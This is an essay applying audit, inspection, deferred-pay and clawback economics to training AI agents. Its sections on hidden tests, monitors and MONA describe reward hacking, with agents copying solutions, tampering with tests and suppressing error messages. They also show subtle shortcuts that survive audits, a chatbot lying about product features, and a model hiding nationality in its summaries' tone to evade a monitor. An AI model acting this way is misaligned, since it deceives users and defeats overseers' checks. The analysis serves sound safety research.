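Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 73 per cent of plants had dust and soot emissions just below the legal limit (75 to 100 per cent of it). Engineers who checked found 19 per cent of plants in that range and 59 per cent over the limit. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent across all pollutants. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come just from hiring better auditors.

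About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new arrangement than in the comparison group. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator kept its harshest penalties for extreme pollution, so an honest report was unlikely to bring a severe penalty for a plant slightly over the limit. A few very dirty plants in the comparison group also enlarged the difference, which fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the most extreme 1 per cent of readings.

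Each plant got the whole package, so the experiment can't show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped, but the experiment didn't randomise it separately. The parts also depend on each other. An auditor on a fixed fee could still take a bribe if nobody repeated the readings, and repeating them would achieve less if plants could still hire the most lenient auditor.

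### Random or scheduled?

Auditors in Gujarat still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls on the day of the visit and switch them off afterwards. Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020), in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*, call this window dressing and ask when a principal should inspect without warning. In their model, a firm's effort makes high quality more likely, but quality also changes by chance, and only an inspection reveals it to the public. Effort made long before an inspection does little to improve the result, because its effect may have worn off by then.

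Suppose an inspection T months away motivates the firm e^(−0.1T) times as much as one today, and the firm works only while this figure, averaged over the possible dates of the next inspection, is at least 0.5. With fixed dates, the firm is least motivated just after an inspection. To keep it working then, the principal has to inspect every 6.9 months, which motivates the firm more than necessary for the rest of the cycle. If an inspection instead has the same small chance of happening each day, however long ago the last one was, the firm's motivation stays constant. One inspection every ten months on average is then enough, which means about 30 per cent fewer visits.

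Inspections on fixed dates are better for gathering information. A principal who inspected last week already knows how good the work is, so it would learn little from a surprise visit this week. Varas and colleagues give the example of aircraft, which American rules require airlines to check after a set number of flying hours. Finding faults matters more in this case than motivating the mechanics. If the principal needs both information and effort, the best policy in the model starts with a "holiday" after each inspection, a period without inspections. When it ends, the principal inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool, from which it picks firms to inspect at random.

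The best timing also depends on the type of work. Periodic inspections suit work that mainly brings breakthroughs, and random ones suit work that mainly prevents breakdowns. Suppose a worker who fails an inspection loses the project. An inventor who slacks delays the breakthrough that would have finished the project, so he will probably still be working on it at the inspection date and has reason to fear failing. An engineer who neglects a boiler may blow it up before an inspection that is a year away, so he has less reason to fear that inspection than one that might come next week.

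This argument assumes that slacking leaves evidence that lasts until the inspection. If every inspection found that evidence, and neither breakthroughs nor breakdowns affected the project's length, random timing would have no advantage, because a burst of effort before the visit could not undo the earlier neglect.

With an AI agent, the evidence usually lasts, since the principal can keep a complete log of the run. The principal can also choose which runs to audit at random, after the agent has handed in its work. The agent then can't learn during the run whether it will be audited, so the exact date of the audit matters much less than it did in Gujarat.

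### How many runs to audit

Suppose that an agent in training can attempt a programming task honestly, which succeeds 40 per cent of the time, or take a shortcut that always passes the visible grader. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0. An audit catches 70 per cent of shortcuts. If the developer audits a share a of the runs and a caught shortcut scores −f, shortcuts score on average

1 − 0.7a(1 + f)

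The shortcut no longer has an advantage once its expected score falls to 0.4, the average score for honest attempts. To reach that point, the developer has to audit 86 per cent of runs if a caught shortcut scores zero, or 43 per cent if it scores −1. The table shows how the required audit rate depends on the difficulty of the task.

| Honest success rate | Audits needed if a caught shortcut scores 0 | Audits needed if it scores −1 |
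|---|---|---|
| 80% | 29% | 14% |
| 40% | 86% | 43% |
| 10% | Auditing every run is not enough | 64% |

Audits are therefore needed most on tasks that the agent can seldom complete honestly. A harsher penalty reduces the number needed. With a penalty of −9, the developer could audit only 9 per cent of runs in the 40 per cent case. But training would then depend on rare, extreme scores, and one wrong verdict would cancel nine honest passes.

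Audits can lead training to favour honest work even if the model does not know they exist, whereas village officials in Java had to hear about the audit and worry about it for it to work. Training reinforces whatever scores better on average. If a developer audits 43 per cent of 1,000 shortcuts, the audits catch about 301. Those lose a point each and the other 699 gain a point each, for a total of 398. Since 1,000 honest attempts score about 400, training begins to favour honest work at this audit rate. If the developer audited only 20 per cent, the audits would catch 140 shortcuts, but the total would be 720 and training would favour shortcuts.

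For audits to work in training, the model has to make some honest attempts as well as take shortcuts. If it always takes the shortcut, audits lower its score, but there are no honest attempts for training to reinforce.

Once the model is no longer learning, audits can catch shortcuts but can't train it to stop taking them. Suppose a customer receives 1,000 finished programs, of which 100 rely on shortcuts, and audits 43 per cent of the programs. If an audit detects 70 per cent of the shortcuts it checks for, the customer catches about 30 and misses 70, and the next 1,000 programs contain just as many. Auditing every program would still miss 30. Unless the model responds to the prospect of an audit, its work won't improve until the provider trains a new version.

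### Hidden tests and logs

Held-out tests are the easiest way to audit software because a computer can run them on every attempt once somebody has written them. They easily expose a program like the fake compiler that stored the answers to its visible tests, but they cannot show how the agent got its result. An agent that copied the original programmer's fix from the internet will pass the hidden tests too. If the developer rewards the copied fix in training, the model learns to search for answers instead of repairing software.

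In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen team checked for cheating by reading the logs of training runs. In an early review, agents had retrieved the solution in only 4 per cent of runs, but 72 per cent of those runs passed the tests, compared with 60 per cent of all runs. Runs in which agents tampered with the tests passed less often, at 47 per cent, perhaps because the team had already closed the easiest loopholes.

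The team then built a monitor that compared each run's commands, web requests and edits with a list of suspicious patterns and reduced the reward when it found a match. The table shows the average results on three versions of SWE-bench.

| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without suspicious behaviour | 40.2% | 60.5% |
| Passed with suspicious behaviour | 28.6% | 0.6% |
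| All passes | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The ordinary pass rate fell, so a developer looking only at that would have concluded that monitoring made the model worse. But the monitor also classified which passes were clean, and it would have included any that used a shortcut missing from its list. The true improvement may therefore be smaller than the table shows.

### Honest work that fails the audit

Audits can also condemn honest work. If they condemn 10 per cent of honest successes, the share of runs that the developer has to audit rises from 86 to 91 per cent when a caught shortcut scores zero, and from 43 to 45 per cent when it scores −1. That increase seems tolerable, but these mistakes also cause a problem that grows as cheating becomes rarer.

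Suppose training has gone well and only 50 of 1,000 passing runs rely on shortcuts. If the developer audits all 1,000, the audits catch 35 of the shortcuts but wrongly penalize 95 honest runs, so almost three-quarters of the penalties are mistaken. The model may then learn to avoid whatever made those honest runs look suspicious, such as an unusual but sound method.

If a second audit with the same error rates had to confirm each verdict, and its mistakes were independent of the first's, the developer would penalize about 25 shortcuts and 10 honest runs. It would catch fewer cheats, but most penalties would be deserved.

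Ordinary tests can be unfair too. The Qwen team found tasks whose instructions depended on private Slack conversations, and a test that required a spelling mistake in the output. Faults like these were unusually common among tasks that the team's model never solved, so a developer could easily mistake a broken task for a hard one. The team used an AI judge to remove such tasks before training, and the resulting model did better on two of three benchmarks and about the same on the third.

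*UserSWE* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) corrects the test instead. If an agent fixes a bug in a way the test's author did not foresee, the system can propose a revised test and count a pass on that. This credits some good work that the original test would have rejected, but a careless judge could also revise a test until bad work passes.

### Cheap checks first

A developer can save money by using a cheap scan to choose which runs get a full audit. Suppose 100 of 1,000 passing runs rely on shortcuts. The scan costs $1 a run and flags 90 per cent of the runs with shortcuts, but also 20 per cent of the others. A full audit costs $20 a run and catches 70 per cent of the shortcuts in the runs it examines.

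Scanning every run costs $1,000 and flags 270 runs. Auditing those costs another $5,400 and catches 63 shortcuts. For the same $6,400, the developer could audit 320 runs chosen at random, which would catch about 22 shortcuts. But an agent whose shortcuts never trigger the scan would never face a full audit, so auditing some unflagged runs at random is still worthwhile.

Customers can use the same idea to pay a provider that might secretly run a cheaper model than the one it promised. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) studies contracts in which the customer first sees a rough signal, such as the length of an answer or the result of a few tests, and then decides whether to pay for a closer look. The provider's fee depends on what the customer finds.

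In one of their examples, inspection can use up the entire gain from the work. A good model costs the provider 1 to run and produces work worth 2 to the customer. A bad model costs nothing to run and produces nothing of value. The rough signal is useless, but the customer can pay 1 for an inspection that reveals which model did the work. A customer who inspects every job pays 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, which together equal the full value of the work.

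Random inspection seems to solve this. Suppose the customer inspects one job in ten, paying 10 if the work is good and nothing for the other nine. On average, the provider still earns 1 per job, but inspection now costs only 0.1, so the customer keeps 0.9. Inspecting one job in a hundred and paying 100 would be better still. Saig and colleagues show that in such cases there may be no best contract, because the customer can always gain by inspecting less often and promising more.

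Such a contract would be hard to enforce. Each inspection of good work costs the customer 11, so the customer gains by skipping it and claiming that the job was not chosen. Saig and colleagues therefore consider two restrictions. In one, the customer cannot commit to a rate of inspection. In the other, inspection can lower the fee but never raise it. With either restriction, a best contract exists again, and random inspection can still save money. The problem doesn't arise when a developer trains its own model, because the developer controls the scores and training does not depend on a promise.

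### Using one agent to audit another

People are too slow and expensive to audit every run, so developers also use AI models as auditors. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) had one agent install and configure software for tests. It often reported success when the program was still on a setup screen or contained placeholder data, so a separate audit agent checked screenshots and logs instead of relying on the first agent's report.

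Aggarwal and colleagues also had a second model review an agent's work when the agent stopped and point out what was left to do. On a benchmark of 200 long tasks, one for each of 200 programs, this raised Gemini 3 Flash's pass rate from 11.5 to 14 per cent, or about five more tasks. The review helped by giving the agent another chance, so the gain is not evidence that the agent would work more carefully if it expected an audit.

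In Gujarat, independence meant that the factory neither chose nor paid the auditor. An AI auditor earns no fee, but it may share the working agent's blind spots. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that models overrate output from their own model family, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 check each other's verdicts. One model wrote the verdict and the other could change it before it became final, and they swapped roles between tasks. Test results remained the main evidence, and the models judged only what the tests could not settle.

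A model can still be useful for checking its own family's work if it has firmer evidence than its own opinion. In *VeriHarness* (2026), the same model compares several attempts at a task and looks for evidence in the files and tools, checking claims on which the attempts agree as well as those on which they differ.

*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) compares 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents, using seven models. Instructions at the start or reminders during the work brought only modest gains, which varied between models. Overall, the results supported independent review.

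### When the audit becomes the target

An audit that affects the score becomes part of the grader, and training can reinforce behaviour that exploits its weaknesses too. The 70 per cent detection rate in the earlier example could be an average of two different rates. Suppose that three-quarters of shortcuts are crude and audits catch 90 per cent of them, while the rest are subtle and audits catch only 10 per cent. If the developer audits 43 per cent of runs and a caught shortcut scores −1, crude shortcuts score 0.23 on average and honest attempts score 0.40, but subtle shortcuts score 0.91. Training would remove the crude shortcuts and reinforce the subtle ones. Audits would then catch fewer shortcuts, which the developer might mistake for success.

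The Qwen team saw similar gaming when it trained models to build web pages. One AI judge scored the code and screenshots of the finished page, and the models learned to raise their scores by writing longer and longer code. Another judge scored the page from a recording of a program clicking its buttons and filling in its forms in a browser. Padding the code did not raise that judge's scores, and the models trained with it did better on new tasks.

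The team updated its log monitor throughout training to keep it useful. After each round, an AI reviewer examined a sample of runs, especially those that had passed or triggered the monitor, and added recurring new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as a model improves. But updating the monitor works only if the reviewer can recognise the new shortcuts, and a model might eventually find some that the reviewer cannot.

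Hidden tests also become less reliable when a developer uses them to choose between versions of a model, even if no agent ever sees them. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions, each with a 60 per cent chance of passing any given test. On 100 hidden tests, the luckiest version will score about 69 per cent. If the developer reports that score, it will be about nine points too high, although nobody has cheated. Choosing among many versions can also favour one that happens to exploit a weakness in the tests.

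A developer can guard against this by keeping some checks out of both training and the choice between versions. The experiments in Java and Gujarat included similar checks. Olken's engineers played no part in punishing the villages, and Duflo and colleagues' final survey did not affect the auditors' pay. With AI agents, experts might review work on new tasks by hand after training has finished. If the results are poor and the developer changes the training, the next review needs new tasks, because repeating the old ones until the score improves would turn them into another target.

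## Deferred pay and clawbacks, and the longer horizon they create

An audit at delivery cannot find a failure that has not happened yet. A borrower may keep up the payments on a bad loan for three years before defaulting, and by then the banker who approved it has collected several bonuses. Employers can make pay depend on these later results by deferring part of a reward until some of the results are known, or by taking back a reward already paid, which is called a clawback. Regulators imposed both on banks after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008.

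### A banker's bonus

British banks must defer part of the bonus of anyone whose decisions could put the bank at serious risk. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises them, used to require up to seven years' deferral for some senior managers. The PRA's *PS21/25* (2025) cut the minimum to four years for everyone covered. A bank must defer 40 per cent of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60 per cent of anything above that. At least half of the whole bonus must be in shares or similar instruments, which lose value if the bank does badly. EU law similarly requires banks to defer at least 40 per cent of a bonus, or 60 per cent of a very large one, for four or five years.

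Suppose a banker approves a loan in the middle of 2026 and receives a £1 million bonus for that year in early 2027. The bank has to defer £264,000 of the first £660,000 and £204,000 of the rest, or £468,000 in all. It can pay this in four yearly instalments of £117,000, from early 2028 to early 2031. If the loan goes bad in the autumn of 2029, the bank can cancel the last two instalments, worth £234,000, but it has already paid out £766,000.

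The PRA found that 70 per cent of bad outcomes in banks emerged within four years of the original decision, but fewer than half within three. More than half of bad decisions like this banker's would therefore emerge after the bank had paid at least three-quarters of the bonus. The PRA accepted the shorter period partly because most other countries use a similar one and British banks compete with foreign ones for staff.

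The PRA expects banks to freeze unpaid instalments while they investigate a banker, and banks can also cut awards from other years. Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2022) note in *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* that banks can claw back bonuses for seven to ten years after severe failures. But a bank can cancel money it still holds much more easily than it can recover money the banker may have spent.

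### Taking pay back after a restatement

The main American rule, Rule 10D-1, covers nearly all listed companies and applies to pay for financial periods ending on or after 2 October 2023. When a company has to restate (correct) its published accounts, it must recover any bonus that current and former executive officers received in the previous three financial years because of the wrong figures. The law firm Gunderson Dettmer points out that the rule covers small corrections as well as large ones, and applies even if nobody did anything wrong.

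For example, an executive receives a $500,000 bonus because the company reported a profit of $100 million. The company later corrects the profit to $96 million, for which the bonus formula would have paid $380,000. The company must recover the $120,000 difference even if the executive knew nothing about the error.

An earlier law, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, let the SEC recover bonuses from chief executives and finance chiefs only if the restatement resulted from misconduct. According to *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2015), the SEC rarely used this power, probably because it had limited resources and misconduct is hard to prove. Rule 10D-1 doesn't require proof of misconduct, but it gives boards less flexibility. Peirce (2022), an SEC commissioner, objected that it stops them from deciding when recovery is worth the effort. The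 rule does let a company forgo recovery in some cases, such as when outside help would cost more than the amount at stake.

Recoveries have been rare and mostly small. *Dodd-Frank Clawbacks* (Ervine, 2026) reports a survey in which 118 companies had described the results of checking whether they had to recover pay. Only 19 had to, and they had recovered $9.8 million in total, in amounts from $2,900 to $3.8 million, with a median of $193,000. One company waived repayment because it could not contact its former executives. Ervine's *Clawbacks* (2026) reports that 142 companies indicated in the first half of 2026 that they had corrected an error in their accounts, but only four disclosed a clawback, compared with six in the first half of 2025.

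We can't tell from these counts whether the rule works. Clawbacks would be rare if executives had become more careful, but also if most corrections had no effect on bonuses, or if executives had found ways to meet their targets that never lead to a restatement.

### When a longer wait backfires

Making bankers wait longer for their bonuses may not make them more careful, according to Hoffmann and colleagues. Regulators set the minimum wait, but shareholders still decide how large the bonus is and how much care it rewards. If shareholders expect the government to rescue a failing bank, they do not bear the full cost of failure, so they may want their managers to take more risk than the public would like. A deferral rule does not change that preference, only how much shareholders have to pay for a given amount of care.

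In Hoffmann and colleagues' model, a manager's care makes the bank less likely to fail, and this effect lasts for years. Each further year of survival is therefore a little more evidence that the manager was careful, so a bonus that depends on longer survival rewards care more accurately. But managers prefer to be paid sooner, so shareholders have to pay them more if they pay later.

Suppose shareholders can get ordinary care from a manager by paying a bonus of £1 million after two years, or great care by paying £1.5 million after four. Each extra year of delay costs them another 10 per cent of the bonus, to compensate the manager for waiting. The table shows how much a minimum deferral period would add to the cost of each contract.

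| Minimum deferral | Added cost of ordinary care | Added cost of great care |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years | £100,000 | 0 |
| 4 years | £200,000 | 0 |
| 6 years | £400,000 | £300,000 |
| 8 years | £600,000 | £600,000 |
| 10 years | £800,000 | £900,000 |

A four-year rule raises the cost of the contract for ordinary care but not the contract for great care, so it gives shareholders a reason to ask for great care. Longer periods raise the cost of both contracts, and the cost of great care rises faster because its bonus is larger. Beyond eight years, great care is more expensive relative to ordinary care than it would be with no rule, so shareholders have reason to ask for less care.

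The example assumes that careful managers already wait longer for their pay. In the model, this always holds when managers have good offers elsewhere. Those offers set the total value of the pay package, so shareholders can get more care only by tying pay to longer survival. If managers have few alternatives, shareholders may prefer to raise the bonus instead, and then even a short deferral rule can reduce care.

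Adding a clawback on bonuses makes little difference in the model. Shareholders who have to wait until year four to pay a bonus will already choose to make it depend on the bank's survival until then. They can also turn part of the bonus into salary, which the clawback does not cover. Research by Colonnello and others, cited by Hoffmann and colleagues, found banks adjusting pay in this way. Hoffmann and colleagues would rather make shareholders put more of their own money into the bank, so that failure costs them more.

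This is all theory, and the point at which deferral becomes harmful depends on quantities that no regulator knows exactly, so we can't tell from the model whether Britain's four years is too long or too short. The model does suggest a difference between training an AI agent and regulating a company that trains one. A developer that wants durable work can delay part of the reward without having to compensate an impatient agent for waiting, although the developer has to wait too. But if a regulator imposed the delay on a developer that mainly wanted high test scores on release day, the developer could give more weight to rewards the rule didn't cover.

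### Accurate accounts, smaller research budgets

Chan and colleagues studied 236 American companies that had adopted clawbacks by 2009, before the law required them, and matched each with a similar company that had not. After adopting clawbacks, these companies relied less on accruals that raised reported profit, such as optimistic estimates of bad debts. But they turned to real earnings management, which changes the business itself. Compared with the matched companies, they cut spending on research, advertising and overheads by about 2.4 per cent of assets. Their cash flow from operations also fell, as one would expect from discounts and generous credit, though there was no sign of overproduction.

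Of the companies with clawbacks, 58 per cent switched from accruals to real earnings management, compared with 30 per cent of those without. Total earnings management did not fall, and may have risen slightly (p = 0.064). The switch occurred mainly in companies with good prospects for growth and in those whose large investors traded often, where missing a forecast is likely to hurt most.

Chan and colleagues found that companies that increased real earnings management after adopting a clawback had higher profits and share returns at first, but that the advantage had disappeared after three years. A clawback tied to restatements could not have recovered bonuses from the good years, because the accounts accurately recorded business decisions such as cutting research, however badly those turned out. Deferred shares might have made executives bear some of the later loss, since an executive who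 could not sell for four years would still have held the shares when the price fell back.

The companies chose to adopt clawbacks, so some other change may have caused the switch. Chan and colleagues found that a hidden difference would have to change a company's odds of adopting a clawback more than fourfold to overturn the comparison. That is reassuring, but it does not establish cause as an experiment would. Their data also predate Rule 10D-1, and companies that the law requires to adopt clawbacks may respond differently from those that chose to.

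Earlier studies that Chan and colleagues cite found that after companies adopted clawbacks, they made fewer misstatements and investors trusted their reported earnings more. But David Denis pointed out that an executive who would lose money after a restatement has a reason to resist one. Fewer restatements could therefore mean better accounts or more errors left uncorrected.

Peter Kroos, Mario Schabus and Frank Verbeeten studied how companies changed finance chiefs' pay between 2007 and 2013. The trade publication CFO reports that the link between finance chiefs' bonuses and return on assets nearly doubled after companies adopted clawbacks. The increase was smaller where internal controls were weak. Kroos and colleagues see the stronger link as a benefit, because companies could safely reward finance chiefs for business results once a clawback discouraged false accounts.

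That is consistent with what Chan and colleagues found, and may help explain it. The clawback gives a finance chief less to gain from faking this year's profit, but a bonus that depends more heavily on that profit gives them more to gain from postponing research. Ralf Ewert and Alfred Wagenhofer predicted something similar in a 2005 model. In it, tighter accounting rules made reported earnings more believable, which made it more worthwhile to raise them by changing real business decisions.

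### Changing a score after the fact

A developer cannot take back a reward from an AI model the way a company takes back a bonus, because the reward was only a number used to adjust the model. But the developer can do two similar things in training.

An AI developer can defer the reward by keeping the record of a run, waiting to see how the work holds up, and only then training on that record. But a run from three months ago shows what an older version of the model did, and the more the model has changed since, the less useful that run is for training the current one.

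The developer can instead train on the score at hand-in and correct it later. If a program scores 1 at hand-in and fails on day 60, the developer can train on the same run again with a negative score. But by then the model has spent two months learning to repeat what it did in that run, and it may have developed other habits that build on that behavior.

As with audits during training, neither method requires the model to look ahead.

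The obvious cost is time. Suppose defects surface after 90 days on average, at a constant rate. The share that has surfaced by day t is then

1 − e^(−t/90)

which comes to 28 per cent by day 30, 63 per cent by day 90 and 98 per cent within a year. The next table applies this to 1,000 programs that all passed their tests, of which 200 have a defect.

| Day of scoring | Defects surfaced | Defective programs still scored as good | Share of "good" programs with a defect |
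|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28% | 143 | 15% |
| 90 | 63% | 74 | 8% |
| 180 | 86% | 27 | 3% |
| 365 | 98% | 3 | 0.4% |

A developer that releases a new model every few months would struggle to wait a year for each score, but early scores can still be useful. Suppose 40 per cent of careless programs and 10 per cent of careful ones eventually fail. By day 30, about 11 per cent of the careless programs and 3 per cent of the careful ones have failed. Training on those results would still favour care, though the developer would need about five times as many programs to see the difference as clearly as it could once all the defects had surfaced.

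Early scores mislead when some kinds of defect take longer to appear than others. Suppose one way of writing programs causes defects in 10 per cent of them, and these surface after 30 days on average. Another causes defects in 30 per cent, and these surface after 360 days on average. By day 30, 6.3 per cent of the first group have failed and only 2.4 per cent of the second, so training on these results would favour the method that causes three times as many defects. In effect, the developer would have moved the deadline from hand-in to day 30, and the model would learn to write programs that fail on day 31 or later. A manager under a three-year clawback does much the same by cutting research whose benefits would have come after the three years.

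### Which step caused the failure?

A late result shows that the work failed, but usually not why. Suppose an agent takes 200 steps to build a booking system, and at step 12 it decides to store times without time zones. The system works until the customer opens an office abroad, then books meetings at the wrong hour. If the developer lowers the score of the whole run, training discourages all 200 steps, even though the other 199 may have been sensible.

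Over many runs the good steps should average out, because they also appear in successful runs, but this takes a lot of data. If the bad decision raises the chance of a later failure from 10 to 30 per cent, a developer needs about 60 runs with the decision and 60 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If half of all systems also break for unrelated reasons, such as the customer's own changes, the failure rates become 55 and 65 per cent, and the developer needs about 370 runs of each kind.

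The longer the wait, the more of these unrelated causes there are. Other people edit the code, a supplier changes a service the code depends on, and the customer uses it for something nobody mentioned. Banks have the same difficulty when a loan fails in a recession.

A developer with complete logs can find which line of code failed and which step wrote it, then lower the score of that step alone. This works well for a wrong formula, but less well for an omission or a design choice that seemed reasonable until circumstances changed. Somebody then has to judge whether the agent should have foreseen the change, because punishing every failure might teach it to build for contingencies that will never arise.

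### Showing evaluators the consequences first

A developer may be able to avoid most of the wait by simulating what would happen later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, call this hindsight simulation. They developed it to fix a weakness in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. People usually rate a conversation as soon as it ends, before they know how any advice they asked for will turn out, so their rating of an advice conversation depends partly on a prediction that the model has influenced.

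The main test used a shopping chatbot. A customer wants, say, a television with 8K resolution. The chatbot can see the prices and features of three televisions, but the customer has to ask about them. If none of the three has 8K, the chatbot may get a better rating by falsely saying that one does than by telling the truth.

Liang and colleagues trained the chatbot in two ways, using another AI model as the customer. In ordinary training, the customer immediately picked the better of two conversations. In hindsight training, the customer first decided what to buy, and a simulator then showed how the purchase turned out, such as whether the television really had 8K resolution. The customer then chose between the conversations. The simulator can work without seeing what the chatbot said, so the chatbot cannot improve the simulated outcome by exaggerating.

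They then recruited 200 people to shop with the trained chatbots. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable television cost $1,000 would score 0.8.

| Average result | Ordinary training | Hindsight training |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
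| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted their decision | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' immediate ratings were almost identical, so a company that looked only at those would have had no reason to prefer either one. But on average, customers of the first chatbot would have been better off buying nothing. Hindsight training also improved the model's results on tests of made-up facts and flattery, although Liang and colleagues had trained it only on shopping.

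The shopping task suits the method unusually well because whether a purchase was good depends on one fact, which the simulator can look up and the customer would have discovered on opening the box. The models were also small, and participants in the human study picked from a short list of questions with prepared answers. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of cause and effect will need more elaborate simulations.

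A simulation could run a program with the date set to next year, or have another agent add a feature to it, much as Orlanski and colleagues made agents extend their own code. This could expose in an afternoon some defects that would otherwise take months to appear. But it could miss defects that appear only when, for example, an office opens abroad, if nobody thinks to simulate that.

### An agent with a reason to care about later

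Scoring an agent on later results, real or simulated, weakens the safety benefit of a deadline, because the agent may gain by influencing those results.

Suppose a developer scores a programming agent by how many defects the customer reports in the first 90 days. Careful code would improve that score, but so would code that suppresses its own error messages, because the customer would notice fewer faults. An agent that still had access to the customer's systems could also delete the reports, or talk the customer out of using a feature it knew was weak. Executives whose pay can be clawed back after a restatement have a similar reason to resist one.

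Training on late results may only make careful habits more common, without giving the model a goal about what happens in 90 days. A developer can also cut off the agent's access when it hands in the work, so that it can't delete reports or influence the customer afterward. But the agent could still suppress error messages, because it can build that into the work beforehand. The danger that an agent will tamper with late results is probably greatest with a capable reward-seeking model that has ways to affect its score.

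It is therefore hard to put a time limit on the reward and also reward durability. Waiting longer before scoring lets the developer catch more late defects, but it also gives the agent more time and opportunity to affect the score by other means.

### Rewarding a forecast

One way round this conflict is the method in *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper, which replaces the observed result with an overseer's forecast. At each step the method, also called MONA, favours the action that maximises

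rᴵ + rᴬ

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for later.

In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote a program, which was scored by how many of those tests it passed. The overseer checked whether each test was correct but not whether the tests were thorough. Suppose correct tests score 1 in the first step, and the program then scores another 1 if the tests are easy, because it passes them all, but only 0.6 if they are thorough, because it passes 60 per cent. Ordinary training counts both steps, so it favours easy tests, which earn 2.0 in total, over thorough ones, which earn 1.6. MONA doesn't count the second step when it rewards the first, so both kinds of test earn 1 and easy tests have no advantage.

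With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that all had the same answer, which made them trivial to pass. Its measured score rose, but its programs did badly on good tests it had not seen. The MONA model had a lower measured score but wrote better programs, even though both methods used the same scores for each step.

In another experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided from the rewritten text alone. The researchers set up the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's finances predicted it only 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with concern. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality did not detect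 this. When trained with MONA, the model did about as well as it could without using nationality.

The researchers then made approval depend on an outcome. They gave each summary to a fixed copy of the model, had the copy decide on the loan, and rewarded the summary according to whether the decision was right. The model again hid nationality in the tone of its summaries, although training still optimized only one step at a time. *MONA* presents this as a warning about hindsight feedback, including the method of Liang and colleagues, and recommends relying on forecasts for very capable future systems.

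That warning applies more to some uses of hindsight than to others. In the loan experiment, the copy of the model that made the decision saw the model's summary, so the model could pass that copy a hidden signal. A shopping chatbot, by contrast, cannot change whether a television has 8K resolution. Writing software is closer to the loan case, because the agent writes the program whose behaviour produces the result. For example, a simulation that counts error messages would reward the agent for writing a program that suppresses them.

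An agent trained with MONA won't learn a strategy whose value the overseer cannot see in advance. The paper's example is a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, which baffled experts at the time but turned out to be brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it. MONA also doesn't stop an agent from cheating within a single step, for instance by writing a program that stores the expected answers. The researchers did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, for which they preferred better monitoring.

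Forecasts are also least reliable for the failures that matter most here, because an overseer cannot mark down a latent defect that nobody could recognise at the time. It can mark down duplicated code immediately if it can tell that the code will be hard to maintain, without waiting for a later failure and tracing it to an early step. But a developer that relies entirely on forecasts loses whatever it could have learned from later results.

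A developer can also take a middle position, in which training counts rewards for a fixed number of steps ahead and uses a forecast for everything after that. In a simple grid world where an agent could score twice by blocking a camera, counting more steps made the agent more likely to do so. But when the forecasts were poor, training had to count more steps for the agent to do the task at all.

The developer could also use late failures to improve the overseer's forecasts instead of rescoring the runs that caused them. If many programs broke because they stored times without time zones, the overseer could learn to score that choice lower. No run's score would then depend on what happened after it ended. Neither *MONA* nor Liang and colleagues tested this arrangement, and it would depend on accurate failure reports. If earlier agents had written programs that suppressed their error messages,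 few of those programs' failures would be reported, and the overseer would learn to approve similar programs.

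## Warranties, retained payments and bonds

Deferred bonuses and clawbacks apply to a company's own staff. A buyer who hires another company can instead ask for a warranty, a promise to repair or pay for defects that appear within a set time after delivery. Builders' customers also hold back part of the price, ask for a bond, or rely on liability that the law imposes.

Suppose a builder hands over a €300,000 house, and in the third year the roof starts to leak. The repair costs €20,000.

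| Arrangement | How it works | Who pays for the leak |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year warranty | The builder promises to repair defects | The owner, because the warranty has ended |
| Retained payment | The owner holds back 5 per cent of the price, €15,000, for a year | The owner, who has already released the money |
| Performance bond | A surety company promises to pay, or to get the work finished, if the builder breaks the contract | The owner, unless the builder still had a duty to repair and the bond covered it |
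| French ten-year liability | The law makes the builder answer for serious defects for ten years | The builder or its insurer, if the leak makes the house unfit to live in |

If the roof had leaked in the sixth month, the first three would have helped to different degrees. The builder could have refused to do the repair and still saved €5,000 after giving up the €15,000. A surety that paid the owner would have tried to recover the money from the builder, so a bond protects the owner without relieving the builder of the cost.

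In France an owner can hold a builder liable without proving carelessness. Since 1978 builders have also had to carry insurance for this liability, so the owner can usually recover the cost of repairs even if the builder has gone out of business. But the rule covers every builder in the country, so researchers have no similar French houses outside it to compare when testing whether it makes roofs last longer.

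### Incentive and signal

A warranty can raise quality by giving sellers a reason to do better work and by helping buyers find the sellers who already do.

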